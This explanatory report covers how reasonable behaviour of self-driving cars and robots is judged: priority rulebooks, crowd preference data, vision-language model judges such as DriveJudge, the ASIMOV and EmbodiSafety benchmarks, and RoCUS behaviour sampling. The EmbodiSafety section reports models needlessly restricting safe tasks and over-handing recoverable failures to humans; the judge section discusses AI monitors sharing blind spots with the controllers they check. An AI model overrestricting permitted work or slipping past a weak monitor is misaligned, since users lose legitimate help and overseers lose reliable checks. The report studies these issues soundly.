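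To decide which trajectory counted as the right answer, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of turning pairwise choices into a ranking. Each trajectory i receives a strength sᵢ, and the model assumes that people prefer i to j with probability

exp(sᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ) + exp(sⱼ)).

A computer gives each trajectory a strength, choosing the strengths that best fit the annotators' choices. In each pair, the trajectory with the higher strength is labelled "more reasonable". Comparisons with other trajectories also affect the strengths, so a label can occasionally differ from the majority's choice on that pair. But the labels are always consistent with a single ranking, while majority votes can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

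Helou and colleagues then compared the experts' rulebook with several models trained on the labels. Each trained model received only the differences between two trajectories' 14 violation scores, and the researchers tested it on scenarios left out of training. Logistic regression multiplies each difference by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A decision tree uses a series of yes-or-no questions, and a random forest combines many such trees, which makes it more accurate but much harder to interpret. The rulebook could not compare 118 of the pairs, mostly because the worst violations were of the rules on left and right clearance, which it does not rank against each other, so the researchers used a small decision tree for those pairs.

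| Agreement (a) | Pairs | Random forest | Logistic regression | Rulebook with decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 180 | 60.9% | 54.3% | 57.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 146 | 65.2% | 65.3% | 66.2% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 325 | 75.7% | 70.6% | 72.4% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 268 | 82.7% | 80.8% | 75.4% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 763 | 93.3% | 90.4% | 86.8% |
| All pairs | 1,682 | 82.3% | 79.1% | 78.4% |

The median annotator matched the labels 84.1% of the time, a figure that slightly favours the annotators because their choices helped determine the labels. The rulebook and logistic regression were practically equal in accuracy, given margins of error of two to three percentage points on the overall figures. That is a good result for rules that experts wrote without any of the data. But about three quarters of the annotators did better than the rulebook, and 61% did better than the random forest.

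Accuracy was lowest on the pairs where annotators disagreed. When they split almost evenly, the label is close to arbitrary, and no method can predict it much better than a coin toss. The pairs on which annotators nearly all agreed are a better test of the rules. The rulebook with its decision tree got about 13% of these wrong, roughly 100 pairs, and annotator disagreement cannot explain those errors.

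### A pedestrian, a car and a strict order of priority

In one pair of videos, the car hit a pedestrian in one and another vehicle in the other. Of 34 annotators, 29 judged the collision with the vehicle more reasonable. Logistic regression and the random forest both ranked the collision with the pedestrian as more reasonable.

Logistic regression can prefer a collision with a pedestrian because it adds up weighted differences, so several small advantages in clearance or lane keeping can outweigh the collision. It is also trained to get as many pairs right as possible, and a pair in which a pedestrian is hit counts no more than any other. Helou and colleagues could have given extra weight to pairs with collisions, which already made up about 14% of the data, but that would not have guaranteed the right order. The rulebook does guarantee it, because no rule outranks the one against hitting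 pedestrians. The five annotators who chose the collision with the pedestrian may not have realised that it happened, since the researchers admit that their videos did not always show clearly whether a collision had occurred.

The rulebook's most striking error involved the same trade-off as the bus example. One trajectory passed far too close to a vehicle on the right, and the other drifted slightly onto the wrong side of the road. All 14 annotators preferred the slight drift, but the rulebook ranked the close pass higher, for the same reason that trajectory A beat trajectory B. A weighted sum can avoid this mistake because a tiny violation of an important rule adds little to the total. But adding up violations can also let small conveniences outweigh a pedestrian's safety, so a developer choosing between weights and strict priorities has to choose which error to risk.

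Other errors in the rules were easier to repair. In one pair of trajectories, none of 14 annotators chose the one that changed lanes to keep its distance from pedestrians on the pavement, so the required distance was probably too large. In another pair, 33 of 34 preferred the car that passed a pedestrian in the road much more slowly, although it scored worse on clearance, so the clearance rule needed to depend more on speed. A third pair, in which people were using a pedestrian crossing, showed that the experts had written no rule about giving way there.

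The engineer could trace each of these errors to a particular rule, because each ranking follows from the most important difference in violation scores. A random forest makes fewer errors overall, but each one is much harder to explain.

### Ignoring small violations

Helou and colleagues suggested ignoring a violation of a higher-priority rule if it is small enough. The obvious way to do this, ignoring small differences between scores, can leave no best path. Suppose the rulebook ignores any difference of less than 0.3 between two wrong-side scores, and there are three ways to pass the bus. The narrowest path has a wrong-side score of 0 and a clearance score of 0.9, the middle path has 0.2 and 0.5, and the widest has 0.4 and 0, where lower is better. On clearance, the middle path beats the narrowest and the widest beats the middle. But the narrowest beats the widest because their wrong-side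 scores differ by 0.4, so every path loses to another.

Wongpiromsarn's risk-aware rulebooks avoid the problem by applying the threshold to each trajectory separately. For a known outcome, the new score is

max{r(x) − γ, 0},

where γ is the largest violation that counts as acceptable. With a threshold of 0.3 on the wrong-side rule, trajectories A and B both score zero on it. The clearance rule then decides, and B wins, in agreement with the 14 annotators. With a threshold of 0.1, A wins again. Because the new scores are themselves rules, the ranking still cannot go round in a circle. The difficulty is to justify the threshold, since the answer depends entirely on it.

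A car also has to choose before it knows what other people will do. Wongpiromsarn therefore replaces r(x) in the formula with a measure of risk, such as the average violation, the worst possible one or the average over the worst few per cent of outcomes. In one example, a car approaches a group of pedestrians on the pavement at 15 metres per second. If it keeps its speed, there is a one in 1,000 chance that someone steps out and the car hits them. The score for a collision is the square of the impact speed, here 225, so the average is 0.225. Gentle braking lowers the collision score to 175. But some pedestrians would take the slowing as an invitation to cross, which raises the chance of a collision to one in 100 and the average to 1.75, almost eight times as high.

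Braking hard to a stop, or moving a metre out of the lane, would prevent the collision. The best option depends on the chosen tolerances. If a one in 1,000 chance of a collision is acceptable, the car should keep its speed. If it is not, the car should move over if the lane-keeping threshold allows a metre's deviation, and stop otherwise. Wongpiromsarn concludes that no trajectory is best under every choice of tolerance. An assessor should therefore ask for a rulebook's thresholds and the reasons for them, as well as its list of priorities.

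The same approach can rank whole controllers as well as single trajectories. In *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, Wongpiromsarn (2026) describes a search for the best controller under such a rulebook. Whenever the search stops, it reports how far its answer could be from the best. Wongpiromsarn tests it on a simulated motorway merge, with rules about collisions, making drivers behind brake, following distance and comfort. Once the risk of a collision is below its threshold, reducing it further does not improve a controller's ranking, which then depends on the lower-priority rules.

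### Priorities that depend on the situation

Chang, Beyazit and colleagues retested the idea on the Reasonable Crowd data with a new rulebook in *ScenicRules* (2026). They collected 19 rules, which can be put in more than 10³⁵ different orders. To make the choice manageable, they sorted the rules into groups and ranked the groups in this order: safety-critical rules, compliance with the layout of the road, "safety-enhancing" rules, behaviour that makes the car predictable to others, and precautions against future risks. They left out progress and comfort because of limits in the data.

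This rulebook matched the labels for 80.9% of the pairs, compared with 78.4% for the earlier one. Adjusting thresholds such as the required clearance raised this to 81.8%, close to the random forest's 82.3%. Chang and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap to differences between people, since the median annotator matched the labels only 84.1% of the time.

Chang and colleagues then let the priorities vary by scenario. For each of the 92 scenarios, a program kept the safety-critical group at the top and reordered the other four to fit the annotators' choices as well as possible. Accuracy rose to 85.97%, or to 85.08% if the program could only swap neighbouring groups. Part of this gain may come from overfitting. Four groups can be ordered in 24 ways and the average scenario has only about 18 pairs, so picking the best order for each scenario would raise accuracy somewhat even if people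 applied the same priorities everywhere. Chang and colleagues do not describe a test on pairs that weren't used to choose the orders.

Chang and colleagues describe a more persuasive case, in which several pedestrians walk up close to the car. The standard rulebook favours an evasive manoeuvre such as a lane change, because clearance outranks predictability. Most annotators wanted the car to hold its course, since the pedestrians had caused the lack of space, and the program put predictability above clearance here. Chang and colleagues suggest that the rules should distinguish violations that the car causes from those that others cause, much as nuTonomy's engineers did for collisions. That would be better than a separate order for every scenario, because assessors could apply the same reasoning to situations nobody has annotated. Other exceptions are easy to state in advance, such as allowing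 an ambulance on duty to put progress above driving on the correct side.

The exact wording of a rule also matters. Chang and colleagues tried a version of the wrong-side rule that applies only when the centre of the car is over the line. This version tolerates any drift of less than half a car's width, so it would reverse the result in the bus example. But it lowered accuracy across all the pairs from 80.97% to 78.95%, which shows that a change that fixes one case can make others worse. Another variant changed how the program decides whether a vehicle is in front, to the left or to the right. It altered the preferred trajectory in only 23 pairs but changed which rule decided the preference in 251. A rulebook's reasons are therefore less stable than its rankings, which matters to an assessor who relies on both.

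Engineers often want a single number for comparing controllers over many scenarios. Chang and colleagues use an "error value", in which breaking a rule adds 2ᵐ points, where m is the number of rules with lower priority. With four rules in strict order, the penalties are 8, 4, 2 and 1 points, so breaking the top rule is worse than breaking the other three together. The error value doesn't measure how badly the controller broke each rule, so drifting 20 cm over the centre line adds as many points as driving a kilometre on the wrong side.

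### What a crowd's agreement can establish

A rulebook that matched the majority's choice on every pair would not necessarily produce reasonable behaviour. The annotators only compared two drives at a time, and both may have been unacceptable. In the pair with the two collisions, for example, the drive that most annotators preferred still crashed into a car.

One remedy is to ask for absolute ratings. For *WOD-E2E* (2025), a collection of difficult driving scenes from Waymo, people rated trajectories from 0 to 10 on five aspects of driving, such as whether the car reacted in time. A trajectory needed at least a 6 to count as safe and feasible. But a high rating does not guarantee safety. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) checked the output of driving models on 151 of these scenes for dangers that an expert driver's path had avoided. Of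 the trajectories in the top band of a score based on the human ratings, 40% added such a danger. The standard was deliberately strict, as it included any plausible future risk. The mismatch may also arise partly because people rated only a few trajectories per scene, and the ones a model produces may differ from these.

The same experiment casts doubt on the reliability of untrained judges. Three researchers from the project agreed with one another on 79% of the scenes, but the other annotators were less consistent because they had trouble imagining the car's motion from a path drawn over camera images. The Reasonable Crowd's videos avoided that difficulty, but Helou and colleagues note that speed and comfort are hard to judge from a simulation. A viewer might miss harsh braking that a passenger would notice.

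The conditions were also narrow. Every scenario took place in sunny weather on one of two simple maps, without traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles. The other road users followed fixed paths whatever the car did. If the car pushed into a gap, nobody braked or swerved, so the annotators never saw the trouble that such driving causes. An accuracy of 80% under these conditions is not evidence of accuracy in rain or among cyclists.

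Researchers can also make agreement look better than it is by discarding the difficult pairs. *DriveCritic* (2025) collected 5,730 pairs of trajectories, many of them from situations where a rule-based score and human preference tend to differ, but left out those that its expert annotator found too ambiguous to judge. *DriveJudge* (2026) found many ambiguous pairs among the rest and removed those too. This makes sense for training a model, since an arbitrary label teaches it nothing useful, but an assessor needs the ambiguous pairs because a robot will have to act in such situations. Helou and colleagues kept their ambiguous pairs, so their data can show accuracy falling as people disagree more.

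Even a large majority can be wrong. Wongpiromsarn describes a motorway with a limit of 65 miles per hour where most people drive at 80. Those drivers might well find 80 reasonable, but their agreement would not make it lawful or show how many more people die at that speed. Nor would a court decide a question of negligence by polling drivers. The Reasonable Crowd used only experienced drivers as judges. They may have been right that a car should hold its course when pedestrians come close, but they were judging from the driver's side. In the British workshops on careful and competent driving, drivers and non-drivers had quite different opinions of the average motorist.

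Crowd data is better for finding faults in a rulebook than for approving one. When nine in ten people reject a rulebook's choice, either the rule is wrong or its author should be able to explain why those people are mistaken. The unanimous verdict on the close pass was a fair reason to change the rulebook. When people split evenly, more annotators will not help, and someone with the authority to set the priority has to do so.

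### Robots in homes and workplaces

The mathematics isn't specific to cars. For the robot carrying hot coffee past a reader's armchair, one rule could require a metre between the mug and any person, and a lower-priority rule could score the time taken. The run that passed ten centimetres from the reader's ear has a violation score of 0.9 on the first rule, and the wider, slower run scores 0, so the slower run wins. The one-metre limit is essential because, if the designer scored every extra centimetre of distance as an improvement, strict priority would send the robot along the far wall, however long that took.

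No dataset directly equivalent to The Reasonable Crowd exists for robot arms or humanoids, and homes have no lanes or highway code from which to derive the first set of rules. The nearest evidence concerns instructions rather than trajectories. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) had AI models write rules for robots in plain English, based on pictures of homes and offices altered to include hazards. A model then read a set of these rules, called a constitution, and judged whether an instruction, such as to leave a lit stove unattended, would violate it.

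With the best constitution, the model's verdicts matched human labels 84.3% of the time, more often than with rules written by people, such as Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. The researchers had a model look for situations in which a rule would give the wrong result and then amend the rule. For example, Asimov's first law forbids a robot to injure a human being, which would rule out life-saving surgery unless an amendment allowed the robot to minimise harm instead. For one constitution, amending the rules raised agreement from 68.7% to 80.6%.

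The 84.3% figure cannot be compared with the driving results because the tasks differ. An instruction to bring someone coffee is harmless, so a check on the instruction would pass both of the robot's runs. A rule has to measure the movement itself to tell them apart. Plain-English rules also have no formula for a violation score, so the result depends on how well the model interprets them.

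## Can an AI model judge whether behaviour is reasonable?

Nobody can watch everything a fleet of robots does. NVIDIA's public collection of driving recordings has more than 300,000 clips of 20 seconds each, which would take one person about 200 eight-hour days to watch. A program can check every clip against written rules, but rules miss context. NVIDIA researchers selected recordings in which human drivers had scored badly on a standard set of rules, and annotators still judged about 85% of the driving reasonable. One driver, for example, had crossed a double yellow line to get round a stopped lorry.

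Evaluators have therefore turned to vision-language models, which respond to images and text in words. Such a model might recognise the lorry as a good reason to cross the line, and it can assess thousands of clips without a break.

### How DriveJudge chooses its rules

*DriveJudge*, built by NVIDIA researchers, uses a vision-language model to decide which rules matter in a scene and ordinary code to measure how well the car kept them.

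The model receives four frames from a clip, in order. Each frame pairs the front camera's view with an overhead map, and the car's path over the next four seconds is drawn on both. The model labels each of seven criteria "Useful" or "Questionable" for this scene. The criteria are lane keeping, driving direction, staying on the drivable area, time to collision, absence of collisions, progress and comfort. The model is instructed not to judge whether the car met them.

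Next, a separate function scores each criterion from 0 to 1. Higher is better here, unlike in a rulebook's violation scores. The final score is

S = Π(gₘsₘ + 1 − gₘ) × Σgₘwₘsₘ / Σgₘwₘ,

where sₘ is the score on criterion m, wₘ is a fixed weight, and gₘ is 1 if the model found the criterion useful and 0 if it did not. The product covers collisions, drivable area and driving direction, so a zero on any of these brings the whole score to zero. The sums cover the other four.

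Suppose a car moves into the opposite lane to get around roadworks. It scores 0.5 for driving direction, 0 for lane keeping and 1 for everything else, and the weights are equal. With every rule applied, the product is 0.5 and the average is 0.75, so S is 0.375. If the model marks driving direction and lane keeping as questionable, S rises to 1. DriveJudge gave a real clip of this kind a score of 1.00, while the fixed rules penalised it heavily.

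A rulebook would let the car leave its lane only to satisfy a more important rule. DriveJudge can drop any rule, including the one against collisions. Its instructions describe collisions as always critical, but the formula doesn't enforce this. An assessor could fix gₘ at 1 for the collision rule to guarantee that it is never dropped.

The researchers trained the model in two stages. First, annotators watched 10,732 stretches of human driving and recorded whether each was reasonable in context. If the annotators approved of a drive that had scored badly on a rule, the researchers labelled that rule irrelevant to the scene, and the model learned to reproduce these labels. In the second stage, the model scored pairs of trajectories and received a reward whenever it ranked the preferred one higher.

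### What 82.83% accuracy means

The main test used 862 pairs of trajectories from the DriveCritic collection. The larger version of DriveJudge, with eight billion parameters, ranked 82.83% of the pairs correctly.

| Method | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| DriveJudge, 8 billion parameters | 82.83% |
| DriveJudge, 2 billion parameters | 80.63% |
| DriveCritic's own model | 76.33% |
| Distance from the human driver's path | 70.53% |
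| Fixed rules | 56.50% |
| Gemini 3.1, given instructions only | 55.45% |
| GPT-5, given instructions only | 55.20% |

Much of DriveJudge's advantage comes from training on similar examples. The smaller version ranked only 58.82% of the pairs correctly after the first stage, and 80.63% after it was trained on other pairs from the same collection. A formula that picks whichever path is closer to the human driver's (fourth row) gets 70.53%, though it takes no account of the scene.

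According to *DriveJudge*, GPT-4 wrote the preference labels and people verified them. A person checking a proposed answer will catch a blunder, but may accept a plausible answer that they would not have chosen themselves. The 82.83% therefore measures agreement with preferences that GPT-4 proposed and a person accepted, which is weaker evidence than agreement with people who chose independently. The labels also don't record how divided people would have been, unlike the Reasonable Crowd data, which has about 24 votes per pair. GPT-5 did little better than chance, so using an OpenAI model to write the labels does not seem to have favoured other OpenAI models.

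The 862 pairs also leave out 304 ambiguous ones, so the result cannot be compared with the roughly 80% that rulebooks achieved on the Reasonable Crowd data.

In a second test, the task was to judge whether single drives were reasonable, using 1,083 clips that annotators had labelled without a model's help. Plain accuracy is misleading here because 76.7% of the clips were reasonable, so a judge that approved every clip would score 76.7%. GPT-5.4 got exactly that score at one setting. A better measure is the chance that a judge scores a random reasonable drive higher than a random unreasonable one, which is 50% for guessing. It was 79% for DriveJudge, 58% for the fixed rules and 49% for GPT-5.4. Newer general models may do better.

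The rule functions helped. The full system reached 78% on this measure, compared with 69% for the smaller model trained to give a score directly, without the rule functions. Vision-language models are poor at judging exact distances, and a few centimetres can determine whether a car has left its lane.

### Changing the reasons

DriveJudge's training rewards agreement with people, regardless of how the model reaches it. The tracking condition from the theory of meaningful human control is stricter because it requires behaviour to respond to the reasons that justify it. Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CARE-Drive*, using the case of the car stuck behind a cyclist on a road with double yellow lines. They asked three versions of GPT-4.1 whether to overtake, with and without a list of human reasons in the instructions.

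The list was the 13 categories of reasons from the earlier interviews with specialists. These include safety, obeying the law, fairness, comfort, saving time, the environment, local customs and the handover of control. The instructions put avoiding physical harm first and gave principles for weighing the rest. They left out the fact that most of the specialists had favoured overtaking.

In the first experiment, the oncoming lane was empty and the car had been following the cyclist for 24 seconds. Each model answered 30 times per condition.

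| Instructions | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 reasons | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| 13 reasons, think step by step | 30 | 28 | 8 |
| 13 reasons, compare both options | 30 | 25 | 11 |

*Number of runs, out of 30, in which the model chose to overtake.*

Without the reasons, the models always stayed behind the cyclist, even when told to think step by step. Suryana and colleagues do not claim that the reasons caused the change, but the added text must have, since nothing else in the instructions differed. It is unknown which part of the text was responsible, because every run with reasons included all 13 and no run used a list of irrelevant reasons for comparison. The models may have weighed the cyclist's discomfort against the law, or any text about trade-offs might have made them more willing to break a rule.

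The second experiment is more informative because it changed the facts of the scene. The scene given to GPT-4.1 now included an oncoming vehicle, and the researchers varied the time until it would meet the car, whether another vehicle was waiting behind, whether the passenger was in a hurry, and how long the car had been following. They also varied whether the model could give a long explanation or only a few sentences.

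Some responses made sense. The odds of overtaking were about 20 times as high with 8.5 seconds to spare as with 1.7 seconds, and nearly four times as high with a vehicle waiting behind. Other responses did not make sense. Having a passenger in a hurry more than halved the odds, and the time already spent behind the cyclist made no detectable difference.

Limiting the length of the explanation had the largest effect. In one comparison with an oncoming vehicle 8.5 seconds away, GPT-4.1 overtook in 93% of runs when it could write freely and in none when limited to a few sentences. When the lane was empty, the limit instead raised overtaking from 77% to 97%. The length of an explanation is no reason to overtake or to wait, so a model that based its decisions on reasons would have made the same choice with or without the limit.

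The unrestricted answers took almost 20 seconds, by which time the oncoming vehicle would have passed. A real car would have to use the short answers, which took about five seconds, and so would behave more cautiously in that situation.

A change of decision shows only that a model is sensitive to something in its instructions. To show that it responds to reasons, its decision must also change in the right direction when a relevant fact changes and stay the same when an irrelevant one does. GPT-4.1's decisions changed in the right direction when safety margins changed, but they also changed when an irrelevant fact did. Even a model that met both conditions might give an explanation that doesn't match what produced its decision. In every explanation the researchers checked, the model acknowledged that overtaking was illegal, whichever option it had chosen.

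### Putting weights on people's reasons

An alternative is to write the reasons down as formulas, so that anyone can see how much each one counts. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, score a trajectory T as

S(T) = B(w) × Σᵢ wᵢ Σ_b αᵢ_b Fᵢ_b(T).

Each person i affected by the manoeuvre has one or more reasons b. Fᵢ_b(T) is how well the trajectory T satisfies a reason, from 0 to 1, averaged over the manoeuvre. The weight αᵢ_b reflects how much the reason matters to that person, and wᵢ reflects how much the person counts. Each set of weights adds up to 1. The cyclist case has three people with one reason each. A policymaker wants the car to stay in its lane, the driver wants to save time, and the cyclist wants to have space and not be followed for long.

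The balance term B(w) penalises weights that neglect someone. With n people and ideal weights wᵢ*, normally 1/n each, it is

B(w) = [1 − √(Σ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²/n) / √(Σ(wᵢ*)²)] × min(wᵢ/wᵢ*).

Equal weights give B = 1, and B falls to 0 if anyone's weight is 0. The table shows the scores for two trajectories before they are multiplied by B. The satisfaction values are invented.

| Trajectory | Policymaker | Driver | Cyclist | Equal weights | Weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
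|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Follow | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

Overtaking wins with equal weights, but following wins when the policymaker's weight is 0.6. With the second set of weights, B is 0.67 × 0.6, or about 0.40, and the final scores are 0.29 for overtaking and 0.32 for following. (Suryana and colleagues give B as 0.487 for weights of this kind, which is the value you get if you leave out the second square root.) B depends only on the weights, so it lowers both scores by the same proportion and cannot change which trajectory wins. It serves as a warning about the weights, which someone still has to choose.

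In the researchers' simulation with equal weights, the trajectory that passed closest to the cyclist scored highest of the four, and staying behind scored lowest. This is probably partly because the formula averages satisfaction over time. If a 20-second manoeuvre includes one second so close that the cyclist's satisfaction drops to 0.2, the average is still 0.96. But satisfaction also decays as the car follows, and following for 20 seconds beyond the cyclist's patience brings the average down to about 0.25. The formula therefore penalises a long wait much more than a moment of danger. Scoring the worst moment instead of the average would help. Anyone who reads the formula can at least find this fault, which wouldn't be possible with GPT-4.1 because nobody can read the weights it gives to safety and patience.

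### Physical common sense in robots

For robot arms and humanoids, researchers mostly test whether a model recognises danger. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks are the best-known series of these tests. For the first benchmark, Sermanet and colleagues generated about 500,000 situations and three million instructions, based partly on hospital reports of injuries. A model's score is the share of its yes-or-no verdicts that match human judgement. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 83.6% in early 2025.

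*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduces ASIMOV-2.0, a harder version of the test. The new version covers the risk and severity of injuries, danger that develops during a video, and limits specific to a robot's body, such as how much force it may use. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, reports that every leading model tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, broke at least 30% of the constraints when the task required combining the robot's limits, the physics and the image.

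The newest in the series, ASIMOV-Agentic, came out in July 2026 with Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that plans a robot's task and passes the movements to a separate controller. Parada (2026) says in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that the benchmark tests whether such a planner refuses unsafe actions, whether it predicts if a task is possible, and whether it asks for human help when uncertain. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the model beat its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting nearby people.

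Hansen and Xu also report that ER 2 correctly identified which fifth of a task a robot had reached in 57.4% of cases. It was better at finding the moment when something happened, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. That is precise enough for reviewing a recording, but stopping a second late while pouring could make the cup overflow.

The most detailed scores from late 2026 come from a different benchmark, *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). It tested 16 models on 1,632 tasks based on generated images and video of robots in homes, workplaces and public places. The model must choose one of six responses: proceed, refuse, ask for clarification, proceed with precautions, recover from a failure, or call a human. It must then identify the risk and propose a workable next step. An answer counts as complete only if all three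 parts are right.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, gave complete answers to 56.1% of the tasks with a single image and 61.5% of those with a sequence of images. The next table shows how five models did on the sequence tasks.

| Model | Right response | Risk also right | Next step also right | Safe tasks needlessly restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 72.4% | 67.0% | 61.5% | 42.1% |
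| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | 65.6% | 57.2% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 65.0% | 58.1% | 52.8% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 54.6% | 40.4% | 26.9% | 22.8% |
| RoboBrain2.0-7B | 14.6% | 13.3% | 9.6% | 1.8% |

RoboBrain, a model built for robots, hardly ever restricted a safe task because it approved nearly everything, including 83.5% of the tasks it should have refused. Claude approved none of those but restricted many harmless ones. Additional safety training can make a model too cautious. When Cui and colleagues trained a small model on 40,000 examples, its complete answers on the sequence tasks rose from 13.1% to 27.4%, but the share of recoverable failures that it handed to a human rose from 7.1% to 55.6%.

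### From judging a scene to acting in it

A model can recognise a danger and still handle it badly. On tasks that called for precautions, GPT-6 Astra proposed an inadequate next step in 27.1% of the cases where it had chosen the right response and named the right risk. In the example of the robot carrying coffee past an armchair, the model would recognise that the person reading there might get scalded but propose a route that is still too close.

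Some of the apparent understanding also comes from the wording of the task. When Cui and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol only the instructions, without the pictures, it still gave complete answers to 32.3% of the single-image tasks, compared with 50.3% when it could see the scene. For example, a model told to hand someone a knife can infer a precaution without seeing whether the blade is pointing at them.

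No robot moves in any of these tasks. A controller has to carry out even a perfect plan, and *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) notes that safeguards on movement can fail when the robot's information about its surroundings is out of date or its model of the physics is wrong. For example, the coffee robot's planner might specify a metre of clearance and the controller might leave ten centimetres.

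One way to narrow the gap is to run the controller inside a video model, which generates what the cameras would see after each action. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), by Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team, describes doing this in familiar and unfamiliar situations. This tests what the controller does without putting anyone at risk, but the results depend on how accurately the video model simulates physics. If the model never generates spilled coffee, for example, the test can't identify controllers that would spill it.

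### When the judge and the controller share a blind spot

Many controllers now start from the same kind of network as the models that judge them, and both are trained on similar images and text. If both fail to detect a glass door, the robot will walk into it and the judge will not flag the plan. Adding more judges of the same kind would not help much.

Suppose a controller behaves unreasonably in 5% of runs, and the AI model judging it misses 10% of bad runs in general. If their errors are independent, the judge misses bad behaviour in 0.5% of all the controller's runs. If the judge instead misses 60% of this controller's bad runs, the figure is 3%. The judge's overall accuracy can be the same in both cases, so an evaluator has to measure how often it misses this controller's bad runs to tell which case applies. Neither *DriveJudge* nor *EmbodiSafety* reports this measurement.

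Indirect evidence suggests that AI judges don't simply favour models from their own developer. Cui and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5 to grade the answers in their benchmark, yet Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came first. When they regraded five models with judges from Anthropic and Google, no score moved by more than 1.5 percentage points, and Claude still ranked first. In a sample of 400 answers, GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict about 93% of the time, while two human experts agreed with each other 99% of the time. GPT-5 passed roughly one in twenty of the answers that people had failed.

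But this was easier than judging an unfamiliar run, because the judge had a reference answer that included the risk. A judge that would have overlooked the glass door can still grade an answer correctly if the door is in the reference. Agreement between different companies' models also does not rule out a blind spot they all share.

The test itself can have the same gap. GPT-5.6 wrote the scenarios and rejected images in which it could not confirm the important details, so a hazard it tends to overlook was unlikely to get into the test. Five experts reviewed the answers. Three others labelled 320 examples without seeing those answers, and their majority choice matched the reference answer more than 90% of the time. This is good evidence about the hazards in the benchmark, but the experts could not label hazards that were missing from it.

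The best protection is to give the judge information the controller doesn't have. DriveJudge's rule functions partly do this, since they calculate distances from recorded positions instead of estimating them from a picture. The benefit would shrink if those positions came from the controller's own cameras and software, because the collision check would also miss any pedestrian the software missed.

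People also need to review some of the runs the judge passed, not just those it flagged. If they check 300 passed runs chosen at random and find nothing wrong, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of passed runs are bad. This takes a few days' work for short clips, and they have to repeat it whenever the controller or the judge changes.

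## How can engineers find out what a controller tends to do?

Human and AI judges can only assess the runs they receive, so engineers also have to choose which situations to run. A thousand random runs would mostly show ordinary behaviour. Engineers therefore use search programs, which try out situations in a simulator and steer the search towards those where the controller behaves in a particular way. Some look for the worst thing the controller could do, while others look for likely situations that bring out a given behaviour, such as jerky movement or passing close to people.

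### The worst case and the likely case

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) separates three goals. Falsification looks for any situation where the system breaks a stated requirement. Most-likely failure analysis looks for the most probable failure. Failure probability estimation calculates how often failures would occur.

Falsification is useful because one example proves that a failure is possible. But *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) points out that falsifying programs tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most extreme one. An engineer who repairs that failure may leave several others in place. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) describes one remedy, which is to train a generative model that produces many kinds of failure.

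Extreme cases can also be irrelevant to how people will use the machine. Zhou and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that swerves most violently when it meets a farm animal at 60 miles per hour. A company that operates only in New York City learns little from this. It would learn more from a milder swerve at low speed when a pedestrian steps towards the car, because that will happen every day. Their method, RoCUS, searches for representative situations like this one. It does not replace worst-case testing, since a rare situation can still kill someone.

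### How RoCUS works

The engineer starts with a distribution of tasks, π(t). A task t is one complete situation, such as a set of obstacle positions and a goal, and π(t) is the probability that the controller will meet it in use. The controller's response to the task is a trajectory τ. A behaviour function b(τ, t) measures one quality of the trajectory, such as its jerkiness.

In "matching" mode, the engineer chooses a target value b*. For example, a planner might want to find road conditions that make a commute last exactly an hour. Almost no run hits a target exactly, so RoCUS gives partial credit for coming close. The weight of a task is

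w(t) = π(t) × exp(−(b − b*)² / 2σ²),

where σ is the tolerance. The program collects tasks in proportion to their weights, so a task appears often if it is likely in use, brings out the behaviour strongly, or both. In the language of Bayesian statistics, π(t) is the prior and the collection is a sample from the posterior.

A sensible σ depends on the units and on how much the behaviour varies, so the engineer sets it indirectly by choosing a "posterior volume" α, roughly the share of ordinary runs that should count as close to the target. The program runs the controller on random tasks and picks the σ for which a share α of the results lies between b* − √3σ and b* + √3σ. The √3 is there because a flat distribution of that width has a standard deviation of σ. Lowering α produces examples that show the behaviour more strongly but are less typical.

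"Maximal" mode is for finding as much of a behaviour as possible. The program takes b, subtracts its average over ordinary runs and divides by its standard deviation to get b₀. It then converts the result to a number between 0 and 1,

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−b₀)),

and searches for values near 1. An average run scores 0.5, and a run two standard deviations above average scores 0.88. The tolerance is the σ for which a share α of ordinary runs has β between 1 − √3σ and 1. To find as little of a behaviour as possible, the engineer reverses the sign of b.

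Both modes use the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard way of sampling from a distribution that is too complicated to sample directly:

1. Pick a random task, run the controller on it and calculate the task's weight.
2. Propose a new task by changing the current one slightly, for example by moving an obstacle.
3. Run the controller on the new task and calculate its weight.
4. Divide the new weight by the old one, with a correction if the change is more likely in one direction than in the other.
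5. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is below the ratio, move to the new task. Otherwise, stay with the current one.
6. Record whichever task is now current, even if it is a repeat, and return to step 2.

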